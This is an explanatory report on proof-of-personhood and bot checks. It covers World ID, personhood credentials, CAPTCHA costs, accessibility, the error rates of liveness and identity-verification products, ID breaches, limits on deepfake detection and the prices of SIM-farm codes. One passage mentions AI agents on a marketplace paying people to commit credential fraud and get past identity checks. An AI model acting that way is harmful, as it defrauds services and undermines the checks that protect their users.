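If you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend, you can convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, and you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. He ends up convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

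World's proof replaces the balls with mathematics and needs no back-and-forth. It relies on a one-way function *H*, which scrambles a number so that nobody can work backwards to the original. The public list of members contains *H*(secret) for each person. When a member visits a website, the phone calculates a second number, called a nullifier:

nullifier = *H*(secret, name of the service)

The phone then proves that it holds a secret whose scrambled form is on the list, and that the nullifier comes from that secret. The proof doesn't reveal the secret or the member's place on the list. If the member tries to open a second account on the same website, the phone produces the same nullifier and the website rejects it. Another website receives a different nullifier and can't connect the two.

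A ticket seller could use the name of a concert in place of the service and sell one ticket per nullifier. That would stop the tout with forty phones, because all the phones would have to use his one World ID, and the seller wouldn't need to know anyone's name. But the proof doesn't stop websites from recognising a visitor by cookies or an internet address.

### Offices and Zoom calls

World says it had verified about 18 million people by 2026, as Porcelli reports, up from 6 million in July 2024. It started selling to employers in October 2026.

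World ID for Zoom puts a badge on the video of anyone who passes its identity check. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*, describes the check as a three-way match between the face photograph from the Orb, a new selfie and the picture on the Zoom call. World offers to place Orbs in offices so that staff can enrol. It names Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and three other firms as its first partners. Some of these partners have a financial interest in World's success, since Pantera Capital and Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm have bought World's own currency.

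The iris scan happens at enrollment, not during the call, so it shows only that the employee enrolled once. The badge depends on comparing faces, so it has all the weaknesses of face checks. An attacker would have to get a deepfake past both the selfie and the call. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days, so someone who took over the account during that time might have the badge too.

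At the same time, World announced a package for banks. According to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026), it combines the World ID app, the Zoom check and AgentKit, a tool for AI agents. Torpey notes that World named no bank as a customer. Banks also need proof of uniqueness less than ticket sellers do, because they already know their customers by name. They mainly need to know that the right person is making a request, which an anonymous proof can't show.

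### Orders against World

Regulators and courts in several countries have restricted World, mostly because of how it recruited people. Torpey lists these decisions:

| Place | Date | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Stop scanning | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Delete the biometric data collected there | World had obtained consent by offering its currency |
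| Philippines | October 2025 | Cease and desist | Payment put "undue influence" on people, so their consent was invalid |

Authorities in Spain and Portugal also halted its scanning in March 2024, and Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025. Adler and colleagues note that some governments later lifted their restrictions.

World could answer the Kenyan and Philippine objections by no longer paying people to enrol. The Hong Kong objection is to the scan itself, so ending payments or improving encryption wouldn't necessarily meet it. Putting Orbs in offices raises the problem of consent again, because an employee whose boss wants a badge on every call may not feel free to refuse, even if nobody is paying her to enrol.

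### One credential from each of several issuers

World's approach depends on one network recognising everybody. In 2024, Adler and colleagues preferred several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. (Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, but the paper says it doesn't endorse World or any other system.) One issuer might check passports, another irises and a third a network of friends, so people could choose which to trust.

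If a website accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open up to five accounts there, which is still too few to pass for a crowd. Adler and colleagues accept this looser limit as a compromise, because unlimited credentials would do nothing against Sybil attacks, and allowing only one credential from one issuer would give that issuer too much power.

They also discuss several objections to their proposal:

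**Issuers could abuse their position.** An issuer could refuse people, drop services it dislikes or invent people who don't exist. Blind signatures and zero-knowledge proofs don't help detect invented people, because their credentials look like any others. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits, published code and keeping as little data as possible. If there are several issuers, people can also leave a bad one, but only for another that the websites they use accept. In Porcelli's system, a government acting as issuer would know who holds tokens but not which sites they visit, and it could stop a person from getting more.

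**Some people would be left out.** About 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Even where credentials are optional, readers might dismiss anyone who posts without one. Adler and colleagues recommend that services require credentials only for extra features, and that issuers offer more than one way to qualify. Porcelli's system offers only one way, which excludes anyone without an EU identity record and a device to hold the wallet.

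**Bans would be harder to escape.** This is partly the purpose, because a spammer couldn't return under a new name, but someone who broke a rule by accident couldn't either. Adler and colleagues reply that services should make their rules easy to find, and they leave open whether people should sometimes have a right to several accounts.

**People lose phones, and thieves steal them.** Replacing a credential quickly makes the old one less valuable to a thief. But if the replacement contains a new secret, it also produces new nullifiers, and the holder looks like a new person to every website. A banned spammer could then return by reporting his phone lost. To prevent this, the issuer has to limit replacements or keep a lasting link between the person and the credential, which weakens privacy. Short expiry dates reduce the need for such records, but everyone has to re-enrol more often.

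A person who loses their World ID can return to an Orb to recover it. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that a thief with a copy of someone's iris might try to recover that person's ID the same way, if he could fool the Orb. World wrote in its own white paper that it expected determined attackers to fool the Orb eventually.

### Paying people to be different

Idena's experience suggests that a thief may be able to buy accounts instead of fooling the check. Its members earned the equivalent of $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks. To discourage them from selling their accounts, Idena locked up a fifth of what they earned. Withdrawing the locked money destroyed the account, so a buyer risked having the seller destroy it right after the sale.

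Selling an account outright made little sense under this rule, so people rented accounts out instead. Organisers whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call puppeteers recruited members, took control of their accounts and, at best, paid them to turn up and solve the puzzles. Twenty-three organisations or individuals controlled at least 40% of the accounts and almost half of the rewards by May 2022, and three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Most of these groups were not genuine cooperatives, but some were, so not every account in them belonged to a puppet.

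This evidence is unusually good because it comes partly from people with a reason to hide it. Nikulin founded Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman held its currency. The evidence may not apply fully to systems that pay their members nothing, since the puppeteers were after the rewards. But someone will have a reason to rent any account worth having. Porcelli cites a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks that include credential fraud and getting past identity checks.

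Cryptography can't stop people from willingly lending or selling their credentials. *zk-X509* (2026), which describes an identity system based on existing digital certificates, treats lending by a willing owner as a limit of every credential-based system. It suggests that legal liability may deter people better than mathematics. To make selling riskier, researchers have proposed tokens that would let a buyer steal the seller's whole credential, but no standard includes them.

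A website could ask for a selfie each time, as World's app can. That would stop someone who had only bought or stolen the phone, but a person renting out an account can take the selfie himself, just as people solved the CAPTCHAs that bots relayed to them.

Requiring each account to belong to a different person raises the price of fake accounts. If an attacker had to match Idena's rewards, a thousand accounts on one website would cost $2,000 to $14,000 for each period of one to three weeks, compared with about $1 for a thousand solved CAPTCHAs in 2010. The attacker would also have to find a new person each time an account was banned. But if the attacker used the same thousand people on a hundred websites, the cost would fall to between $20 and $140 per thousand accounts, which some fraud could easily cover.

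### Lending a proof to a program

People may also want to lend their proof to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues expected this and thought it useful, because a website could then tell that an agent acts for a real person without learning who that person is. If the agent misbehaved, the website could suspend that person's credential. It could also notice when several agents belong to one person, because they would share a nullifier. For example, it could detect a seller using five agents to bid up the price of his own sofa.

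Requiring each account to belong to a different person largely removes the ticket seller's need to tell people from programs. A fan can buy one ticket, either at a keyboard or through an agent, and the tout's program can also buy only one instead of 400.

But a proof that someone lends to their own agent looks exactly like one they rent to a stranger's agent. Porcelli's system accepts both and can only limit how many proofs each person has to lend. Such a proof doesn't help a website that needs to know who is acting, such as a dating site or an online exam. The website can tell that forty accounts belong to forty people, but not whether all forty are following one person's instructions.

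## What honest users have paid

Most visitors have one account and just want to use it, but they go through the same checks as a tout who runs forty. Researchers have mostly measured how many seconds the checks take, although lost time is probably the smaller part of the burden.

### Time

For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues visited 200 popular websites by hand to see which puzzles users encounter. They then paid 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk to solve ten puzzles each, and compared the results with the fastest published attacks on the same kinds of puzzle.

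| Check | People, seconds | People, success | Programs, seconds | Programs, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest slider puzzle | 28–30 | Not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The programs did better than people in every row, though only slightly on Google's pictures. The comparison is a little unfair to people. The figures for distorted text show how often people who saw the same image agreed on the answer, and they rise to between 73% and 93% if capitalization is ignored. The checkbox figures match the share of people Google let through without showing pictures. The other 15% to 29% reflect Google's doubts about honest visitors rather than mistakes by them.

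Half of the workers knew that they were in a CAPTCHA study, while the other half thought they were testing forms for opening an account. The second group took 27% longer on average, so studies that announce their purpose may understate how long puzzles take in ordinary life. Age mattered too. Each extra year added about 0.09 seconds, which would make a 70-year-old 4.5 seconds slower than a 20-year-old. (Only 58 of the study's 1,400 participants were 60 or over, so the estimate is rough at that end.)

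In a follow-up experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 workers who started gave up before finishing. Those filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve puzzles. Every group faced CAPTCHAs, so the experiment didn't measure how many would have quit a form without one. Doubling the pay halved the drop-out rate for the account forms but raised it by half for the plain puzzles, which suggests that chance also played a part.

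*Dazed & Confused*, a later study by three researchers, two of them from the same team, timed people who did not know they were being timed. For the study, the computing school at the University of California, Irvine, ran reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months on its pages for opening accounts and recovering passwords. The 3,625 users took an average of 1.85 seconds to tick the box and 10.4 seconds to solve the pictures. About a fifth of the checks led to pictures, and the average across all checks was 3.53 seconds. The users were mostly students on a fast campus network, so these times are close to a best case.

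From this the researchers estimated that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. The calculation has two parts:

- distorted text: 100 million a day × 5 years × 9.8 seconds = 497 million hours
- reCAPTCHA v2: 100 million a day × 9 years × 3.53 seconds = 322 million hours

In their introduction, the researchers attribute the whole total to v2, but most of it comes from the older puzzles. The bigger weakness is the figure of 100 million a day, which comes from a 2010 Google help page. The researchers hold it constant for 14 years, although they think use has grown a lot. They also call it the number of daily users in one place and the number of puzzles in another.

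The time per puzzle is just as uncertain. Cloudflare estimates that a CAPTCHA takes 32 seconds on average, nine times as long as the Irvine average. With that figure, the same arithmetic gives 2.9 billion hours for v2 alone. The estimate of 819 million hours is therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Shared among a billion people, it comes to only 49 minutes each over 14 years.

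In the same study, the researchers value the tracking cookies that Google gained from reCAPTCHA at $888 billion, a much larger but less reliable figure. They multiplied the lifetime value of one cookie by the number of v2 checks, but a browser can keep the same cookie through hundreds of checks, so this counts the same people repeatedly.

### People who can't do the task

An average also leaves out anyone who never gets through. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, describes these people in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021). Blind people use software that reads web pages aloud, but it can't read a picture of distorted letters, and a written description would give programs the answer. Dyslexic people may see the letters but be unable to decipher them. Even simple sums exclude some people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers.

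W3C's accessibility guidelines allow a CAPTCHA if the site also offers a version that uses a different sense, usually hearing. An audio version is useless to someone who is both deaf and blind, and it is often little help to someone who is only blind. Designers distort the sound for the same reason they distort the letters. When Hotmail introduced sound puzzles, four testers with good hearing couldn't understand them. A sound also ends before listeners can study it as they would a picture, and many sites play a new puzzle instead of repeating the old one.

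Researchers at the University of Maryland got past Google's sound puzzles 90% of the time by using Google's own speech recognition. Google then sometimes refused to play the sound at all and told visitors, "Your computer or network may be sending automated queries." This locked out blind visitors, who couldn't go back to the picture puzzles as sighted visitors could.

W3C's note lists barriers but gives no count of the people who gave up. It is a draft from December 2021, so some details of Google's product may have changed. Most of the barriers come from the tasks themselves, though, so an update won't remove them.

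Escalation can help disabled users. W3C welcomes checks that set no task, such as behaviour scoring, as long as they work. It also sees advantages in using a hardware device as evidence that its owner is a real person, because people can choose a device that suits them, unless a service accepts only a few approved phones. These checks take less effort but can reveal more about users. W3C notes that disabled people are generally reluctant to disclose their disability online, and a record of how they browse might reveal it anyway. People who clear cookies or browse privately to protect themselves may be given the inaccessible puzzle again. Under one proposal, disabled people would register for an exemption, but they and the organisations that serve them mostly oppose it because it threatens their privacy and singles them out.

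### Voices, faces and age

Biometric checks exclude different people. A customer who doesn't speak can't use a bank's voiceprint check, and at HSBC neither can one who speaks through a synthesiser. A selfie check may require a blind person to centre their face in a frame they can't see. Age wears down fingerprints until some scanners can't read them. For such reasons, European standards for public purchasing and American federal accessibility rules don't allow systems that rely on a single biometric.

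The usual fallback is a code sent to a phone, which also doesn't work for some users. Deaf people can't use a voice call, and some people have no phone on which they can read a text. W3C gives the example of Webex, an online meeting service, which called users and asked them to press a key. A blind user had to find the key by listening to the phone's screen reader while Webex's recording played over it through the same speaker.

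Few measurements exist of how often blind and deaf people fail voice and face checks, but there is better evidence on age. Before its 2025 rally, the Department of Homeland Security tested liveness products on about 660 volunteers. The active tests wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the gap appeared in 10 of the 12 combinations of product and phone, while differences by gender, race and skin tone were not consistent.

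Passive tests were much easier on honest users, and the median passive product rejected none of them. In the 2025 rally, eight of 12 passive products kept wrongful rejections within the department's limit, compared with two of six active ones, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. However, all but one of those passive products missed too many fakes, so a bank that uses passive tests to spare its older customers from blinking and turning their heads may have to accept more fraud.

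### One honest applicant in ten, at best

A liveness test is only one step in a remote identity check. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other federal agencies, wanted to know how often honest people fail the whole check. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report the results for five products, which they anonymize with animal names.

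Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph an identity card and take a selfie. They repeated this for each product in random order, and nobody told them whether they had passed.

| Product | Honest users rejected | Margin for chance | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ± 4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ± 7.9 points | None |
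| Wombat | 14.6% | ± 4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ± 5.5 points | Black people and people with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ± 8.2 points | None |

The researchers set the margins by repeatedly drawing random samples from their participants and measuring how much the rates for different groups varied by chance. They called a product inequitable only if a group's rate fell outside its margin. By this standard, no product treated men and women differently, or younger and older people.

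Under this standard, Marmot could reject one group 6% of the time and another 15% and still count as equitable. The margins are wide mainly because some groups were small, including the 576 people with the darkest skin. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog also rejected these people at rates close to the upper limit. So the study is good evidence that Dingo rejected Black users more often than others, and weaker evidence that the other products didn't.

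The differences between products are much larger than that. An applicant given Hedgehog instead of Marmot is five times as likely to fail, whatever their skin colour, and applicants don't choose which product they get.

The true rates could be higher or lower than the table suggests. Fatima and colleagues left out people who abandoned the study, who may have struggled most, but a real applicant who fails can usually try again. The researchers also hadn't yet separated the causes, so the rejections may include expired licences and blurred photographs as well as failed face matches. They didn't report how much fraud each product caught, so Marmot may simply have had looser checks. They point out that the alternatives also have drawbacks, since people would have to travel to an office or answer questions that a thief can also answer.

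Newer tests show the same spread. In the 2025 rally, four of seven products for checking documents rejected too many genuine ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a forger was more likely to pass than an honest applicant. Biometric Update also reports that among 16 products for matching selfies to documents, three rejected more than half of the genuine pairs, while Paravision put the rate for its own product below 0.08%. Many of the weaker products are for sale.

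### What happens to the documents

People who fail a check can often appeal, but the appeal usually requires more evidence. Discord asked users who disputed a decision about their age, which may have come from a face scan, for a photo of their government ID. In October 2025 the company disclosed that an intruder had broken into 5CA, a customer support contractor. The breach may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The intruder, who wanted a ransom, also got names, email addresses and messages to support staff, but no passwords.

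SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs. They were demanding a ransom, so they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Discord stressed that the breach was at its contractor, 5CA, not Discord itself, but that probably does little to reassure users who had never heard of 5CA.

A much larger theft followed in September 2026 at IDScan, an identity verification company. A criminal marketplace offered scans of 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice on its website but had told search engines not to list the page (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). A later filing puts the number of people affected at 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). If both figures are right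 and describe the same data, the thieves have about 12 scans per person, which is possible for people who show their licence often but seems high as an average.

People can't change a leaked face as they would a password, and they use the same face at every bank. A government can issue a licence with a new number, but the stolen scan still shows the owner's face, name and date of birth. Li and colleagues needed only one photograph of each victim to make their deepfakes, so a stolen licence can help a thief with both parts of a remote identity check, the document and the selfie.

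Most people's faces are already online, but an identity document also proves whose face it is. Unlike a stolen password, which becomes less useful as people change it, a photograph stolen in 2025 becomes more useful as deepfake software improves. If thieves learn to reproduce irises from leaked data, a service can only get better at detecting copies or stop relying on irises.

### Five and a half honest people for every fraud

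A rejection rate of 5% sounds tolerable, and it is the department's limit for liveness tests. Whether it is tolerable depends on how many visitors are fraudulent. Suppose a service receives 10 million attempts, of which 1% are fraudulent, and its check rejects 5% of honest users and 90% of frauds. It stops 90,000 of the 100,000 frauds. It also stops 495,000 of the 9.9 million honest people, or 5.5 for every fraud. In general:

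honest people stopped per fraud stopped = *r*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*)

Here *r* is the share of honest users the check rejects, *s* is the share of frauds it stops, and *p* is the share of attempts that are fraudulent. The table shows how the result changes with *p*, and what happens if everyone who fails may try once more. Fraudsters also get a second try, so the check stops 81% of them instead of 90%.

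| Share of attempts that are fraudulent | One try | Two tries, if honest people fail only by bad luck | Two tries, if half of the honest people who fail once fail again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 56 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

If people get only one try, the check stops more honest people than frauds unless at least 5.3% of attempts are fraudulent. Checking only suspicious visitors raises the share of checked attempts that are fraudulent, which is the best argument for scoring people in the background first.

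A second try works well if failures are bad luck. At 1% fraud, it then rescues 470,000 honest people and admits 9,000 more frauds. But many failures have a lasting cause, such as a cheap camera, a tremor or a worn licence. If every honest person who failed once failed again, the second try would rescue nobody, and the ratio would rise to 6.1 because the check would stop fewer frauds. People with these lasting problems need a different check, which may mean sending a passport to a contractor, as it did at Discord.

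The 5% figure is also optimistic for a complete identity check. At Marmot's rate of 10.5%, the service would turn away just over a million honest people on their first try.

### Who chooses and who pays

The ratio counts every person equally, but stopping a $5,000 theft matters more than sparing someone another selfie. Deciding whether a check is worthwhile therefore requires weighing the harm of missing a fraudster against the harm of burdening an honest user. The service usually makes that decision, although its users bear much of the harm.

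Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research described a similar problem with security advice in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Experts had long complained that people choose weak passwords and ignore warnings, but Herley argued that ignoring the advice was rational. The advice protects people from the direct losses of an attack, which are small on average because most people are never victims, but following it takes everyone's time every day. People who think the advice takes little effort to follow are overlooking that time.

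The argument applies even more strongly to checks in one respect, because people can ignore advice, but they can only avoid a CAPTCHA by leaving. A shop loses a customer when someone leaves, so it has a reason to keep its check short. A benefits office doesn't lose business when an applicant gives up, and the applicant can't go to a competitor.

If all 9.9 million honest visitors in the example solve a picture puzzle at the Irvine students' speed of 10.4 seconds, they spend 28,600 hours on it. At $7.50 an hour, that time is worth about $215,000, or $2.38 for each fraud stopped. If each of the 495,000 who fail then loses an hour on the phone or in a queue, that adds $3.7 million, or $41 per fraud. The hour is a guess, but even 10 minutes each would cost nearly three times as much as all the puzzles together. Designers may therefore save people more time by making honest users fail a check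 less often than by making it faster.

On these figures, honest users pay roughly $44 to stop one fraud. That would be well worth it to stop someone emptying a bank account but far too much to block a spam comment, so Herley's objection is much stronger against puzzles on comment forms than against identity checks at banks.

Defenders of strict checks can reply that honest users pay for fraud as well. Some lose their savings, and the rest pay higher prices when companies pass on their losses. HSBC UK's figures for its voiceprint are among the few that allow a rough comparison between the effort a check requires and the fraud it prevents. The bank says it prevented £249 million of attempted fraud in a year, which comes to £89 per user. Even if that is ten times too high, a benefit of about £9 a year would easily justify saying "my voice is my password" a few times.

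Whether a particular check is worth having depends on how much more fraud there would be without it, given that some fraudsters will just switch to an easier route. The total lost to fraud, which companies that sell checks like to quote, is little help in judging this. Google's claim that its platform cut account takeovers by 51% is closer to the evidence needed, but it leaves out both the money saved and the number of honest people refused.

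The savings also don't go to the people the checks harm. If a liveness test keeps rejecting a woman of 70, she gains nothing from lower fraud on accounts she can't open.

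## Whether the race settles, stalls or goes on

A service can replace a check that AI has learned to pass with another of the same kind only while people and fakes still differ in some way the service can measure. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how well any detector can do as that difference shrinks. The paper is about text, but its result holds for any two sources, including genuine selfies and deepfakes.

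### The best possible detector

Sadasivan and colleagues measure the difference between genuine and fake samples as total variation distance, or TV. A detection rule flags some share of the fakes and some share of the genuine samples. TV is the largest gap between those two shares that any rule can achieve. It is 1 if some rule separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0 if they are statistically identical.

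Whatever threshold a detector uses, then, the share of fakes it catches can exceed the share of real people it rejects by at most TV. This also limits its AUROC, a common measure of quality: the chance that a random fake gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine sample. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The limit is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Fewest honest users rejected, if 1% of fakes may pass |
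|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 89% |

The last column matters more to a bank, because at a TV of 0.9 a detector can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still reject one honest customer in eleven.

The limit doesn't show that fakes will ever get that close. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models lower TV, but concede that this is hard to test because nobody can measure TV accurately from a limited sample of real text. In an artificial language simple enough to calculate TV exactly, larger networks did come closer to the original. The researchers' TV estimates for GPT-2, an early language model, also fell as the model got bigger.

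### More evidence from the same visitor

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine. A social network that suspects an account can check hundreds of its posts. Each post adds a little evidence, and unless the two sources are identical, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of their posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of posts needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single posts, so halving it quadruples the number. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, calls the original conclusion pessimistic for ignoring that detectors can use multiple texts.

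In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, judging two texts together instead of one raised AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the scores formed bell curves of equal width and the two texts were independent, the second text would have raised it to only about 81%, so something else in the set-up may have helped. Even by that lower estimate, a second text improves detection.

Collecting more evidence helps a social network much more than a bank that is opening an account. The bank may have one selfie video and a few seconds to decide, and asking for more takes up its customers' time. If ten seconds of video were enough when the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake video was 0.4, the customer would have to provide 40 seconds at 0.2 and 160 at 0.1. Those figures assume that each second adds new evidence, but a deepfake that gets the first ten seconds right will probably get the next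 ten right too, so the bank may need even more. This answer to the impossibility result therefore keeps detection possible by requiring more evidence as fakes improve.

### Why faces and voices differ from text

The mathematics also applies to faces and voices, but the total variation distance (TV) between real and AI-generated examples may not shrink as it does for text. A photograph contains millions of measurements, compared with a few dozen words in a comment, and a detector can use a flaw in any of those measurements, even one that no person could see.

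Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, worked out an idealised case in which every pixel is an independent sample. The best detector's chance of error is then at most:

(1 − TV²)ⁿᐟ²

Here TV is the distance for a single pixel, and *n* is the number of pixels. With a TV of only 0.01 and a million pixels, the detector would make less than one error in a billion trillion. But neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are usually alike, so the photograph offers far fewer independent clues than it has pixels. With 1,000 independent clues, the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the error rate, which is no guarantee.

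Attackers can also remove clues by using compression, a phone line or a dim room to destroy fine detail. A bank that refused all poor video would also refuse customers with poor cameras. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, found that as real and fake images become more alike, a detector can't be both highly accurate and highly resistant to small alterations to the image.

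All these limits apply to the best possible detector, which would have to know exactly what genuine and fake samples look like. Real detectors learn from earlier fakes. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) tested detectors on several video generators. One detector had an AUROC of 93% on its easiest generator but 43%, worse than guessing, on a group labelled state of the art. Another fell from 99% to 60%. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025), which tests a program that generates a voice from a photograph of someone's face, notes that detectors trained on particular generators rarely work on unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Generation* (2026) asked general AI models to spot fake portraits. Each newer generator was harder to detect, and the average detection rate for pictures from Gemini 3 was 50.4%.

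In practice, detectors fail well before fakes become perfect. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) predicts that generators and detectors will always be in a "cat-and-mouse" race. That may be right for video, since flaws can occur in so many places. But a bank needs to catch a deepfake when someone uses it, so a detector that can catch it only months later is little help.

### What secret keys leave open

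A check that relies on a secret key, such as the personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues proposed, is outside the race because a better imitation of a person doesn't reveal the key. The race might settle if services checked for keys instead of judging how human a user appears.

With keys, the race would settle for log-ins. But someone must first decide who gets a key, and remote enrolment usually relies on a document and a selfie. Keys still help, because a person enrols once and logs in hundreds of times. A service might reasonably ask for an office visit every five years, even though it can't ask for one at every log-in.

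Recovery is harder, because someone who loses the phone that holds their key has to prove who they are some other way. If the recovery check lets through 1% of fakes, a thief who has 10,000 stolen identities and reports every phone lost will get into about 100 accounts. A stronger key wouldn't reduce that number. A stricter recovery check would, but it would also lock out more people who really had lost their phones.

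Keys don't stop willing accomplices. Idena's system was working correctly when its members rented out their accounts, and the same is true of a system in which a fraudster talks a customer into pressing "approve". As keys make forgery harder, more attackers will have to buy or borrow real people's access, so the price of that access matters more.

### The price at which an attack stops paying

An attacker doesn't need a check to be easy, only profitable. An attack pays while:

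value of an account > cost of one attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs 10 cents and works half the time, each account costs 20 cents, and the attacker makes money on any account worth more than that. On this view, the race stalls once passing the check costs more than most accounts are worth, even if programs can still pass it.

Good data exist on the cost of passing one common check, the code that most large platforms text to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors receive these codes on racks of thousands of SIM cards, called SIM farms, and sell them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices of these codes for more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, is the study behind the index. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average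 prices for the year to July 2025.

The researchers also tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts. They succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and more than 90% with another, largely because many platforms recognise and block the cheap virtual numbers that some vendors use. The table applies both rates to every country, which gives only a rough guide, and assumes that vendors charge for failed attempts.

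| Country of the phone number | Average price of a code | Cost per account, 90% success | Cost per account, 21% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $5.48 | $23.48 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3.60 | $15.43 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.29 | $1.24 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.48 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.09 | $0.38 |

What is an account worth? In 2022, about $10 bought 200 fake comments or 10,000 fake likes. At five cents a comment, a US account that cost 29 cents pays for itself with its sixth comment, and a Japanese one that cost $5.48 with its 110th. As with email spam in 2010, the platform can still make the account unprofitable by deleting it quickly. (The seller has other costs too, so the real break-even point is higher.)

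These prices are approximate. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index averages the prices that a handful of large vendors advertise and gives more weight to codes in plentiful supply, according to its *Methodology*. The same page lists a typical price of around 50 cents per code, well above the American and British averages.

Attackers also look for the cheapest way in. The Cambridge researchers point out that someone can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to post about American elections. Similarly, Japan's high price doesn't protect Japanese readers from accounts registered elsewhere. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the number, so an attacker who wants to pass for a local needs a local one. Codes for these apps cost about $1.02 and $0.89 on average, against $0.08 to $0.12 for many other platforms. Their prices rose by an average of 15% and 12% in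 the month before 61 national elections, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect influence campaigns were buying accounts.

Texted codes suggest that a check can be worth keeping even after it has been beaten. AI can solve a puzzle for a few cents, and Salman and Bicakci's solver runs on the attacker's own computer with no fee per puzzle. But a better model doesn't make a SIM card cheaper. AI may also make each account more valuable, however. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says bots can now adapt their messages to seem more human. If that made an account ten times as valuable, the platform would have to make the check ten times as expensive to pass to deter attackers as well as before.

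The researchers attribute the high price in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID, so it doesn't come only from clever engineering. Where phone buyers have to show ID, a platform benefits from someone else's identity check. The platform's own check looks mild because it doesn't have to ask for such personal information itself.

### A break, a law or a product launch

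So far these arguments have assumed that checks get stricter because attackers beat the old ones. If so, a stricter check should usually follow a break. The dates of some of the main changes fit that only in part:

| Stricter or more intimate check | Date | What came before or with it |
|---|---|---|
| Texted codes for some new Google accounts | By 2010 | Attackers were hiring people to solve puzzles |
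| Voiceprints at banks | 2013–2016 | Product launches, with no sign that AI had beaten the old questions |
| reCAPTCHA's checkbox and behaviour scoring | December 2014 | Google's own software had read its hardest text |
| Apple's Private Access Tokens | June 2022 | A product launch meant to spare people puzzles |
| Selfie age checks in Britain | July 2025 | A law |
| Google's QR code | April 2026 | A product launch, after AI agents had learned to solve puzzles |
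| Face recognition in Mexican bank branches | July 2026 | A banking rule |

Only the texted codes clearly followed abuse by outsiders, who were using people, not AI. The QR code is a mixed case. The list isn't a random sample, and a company may respond to attacks it never makes public. Still, attacks alone don't explain the checks in at least the British and Mexican rows.

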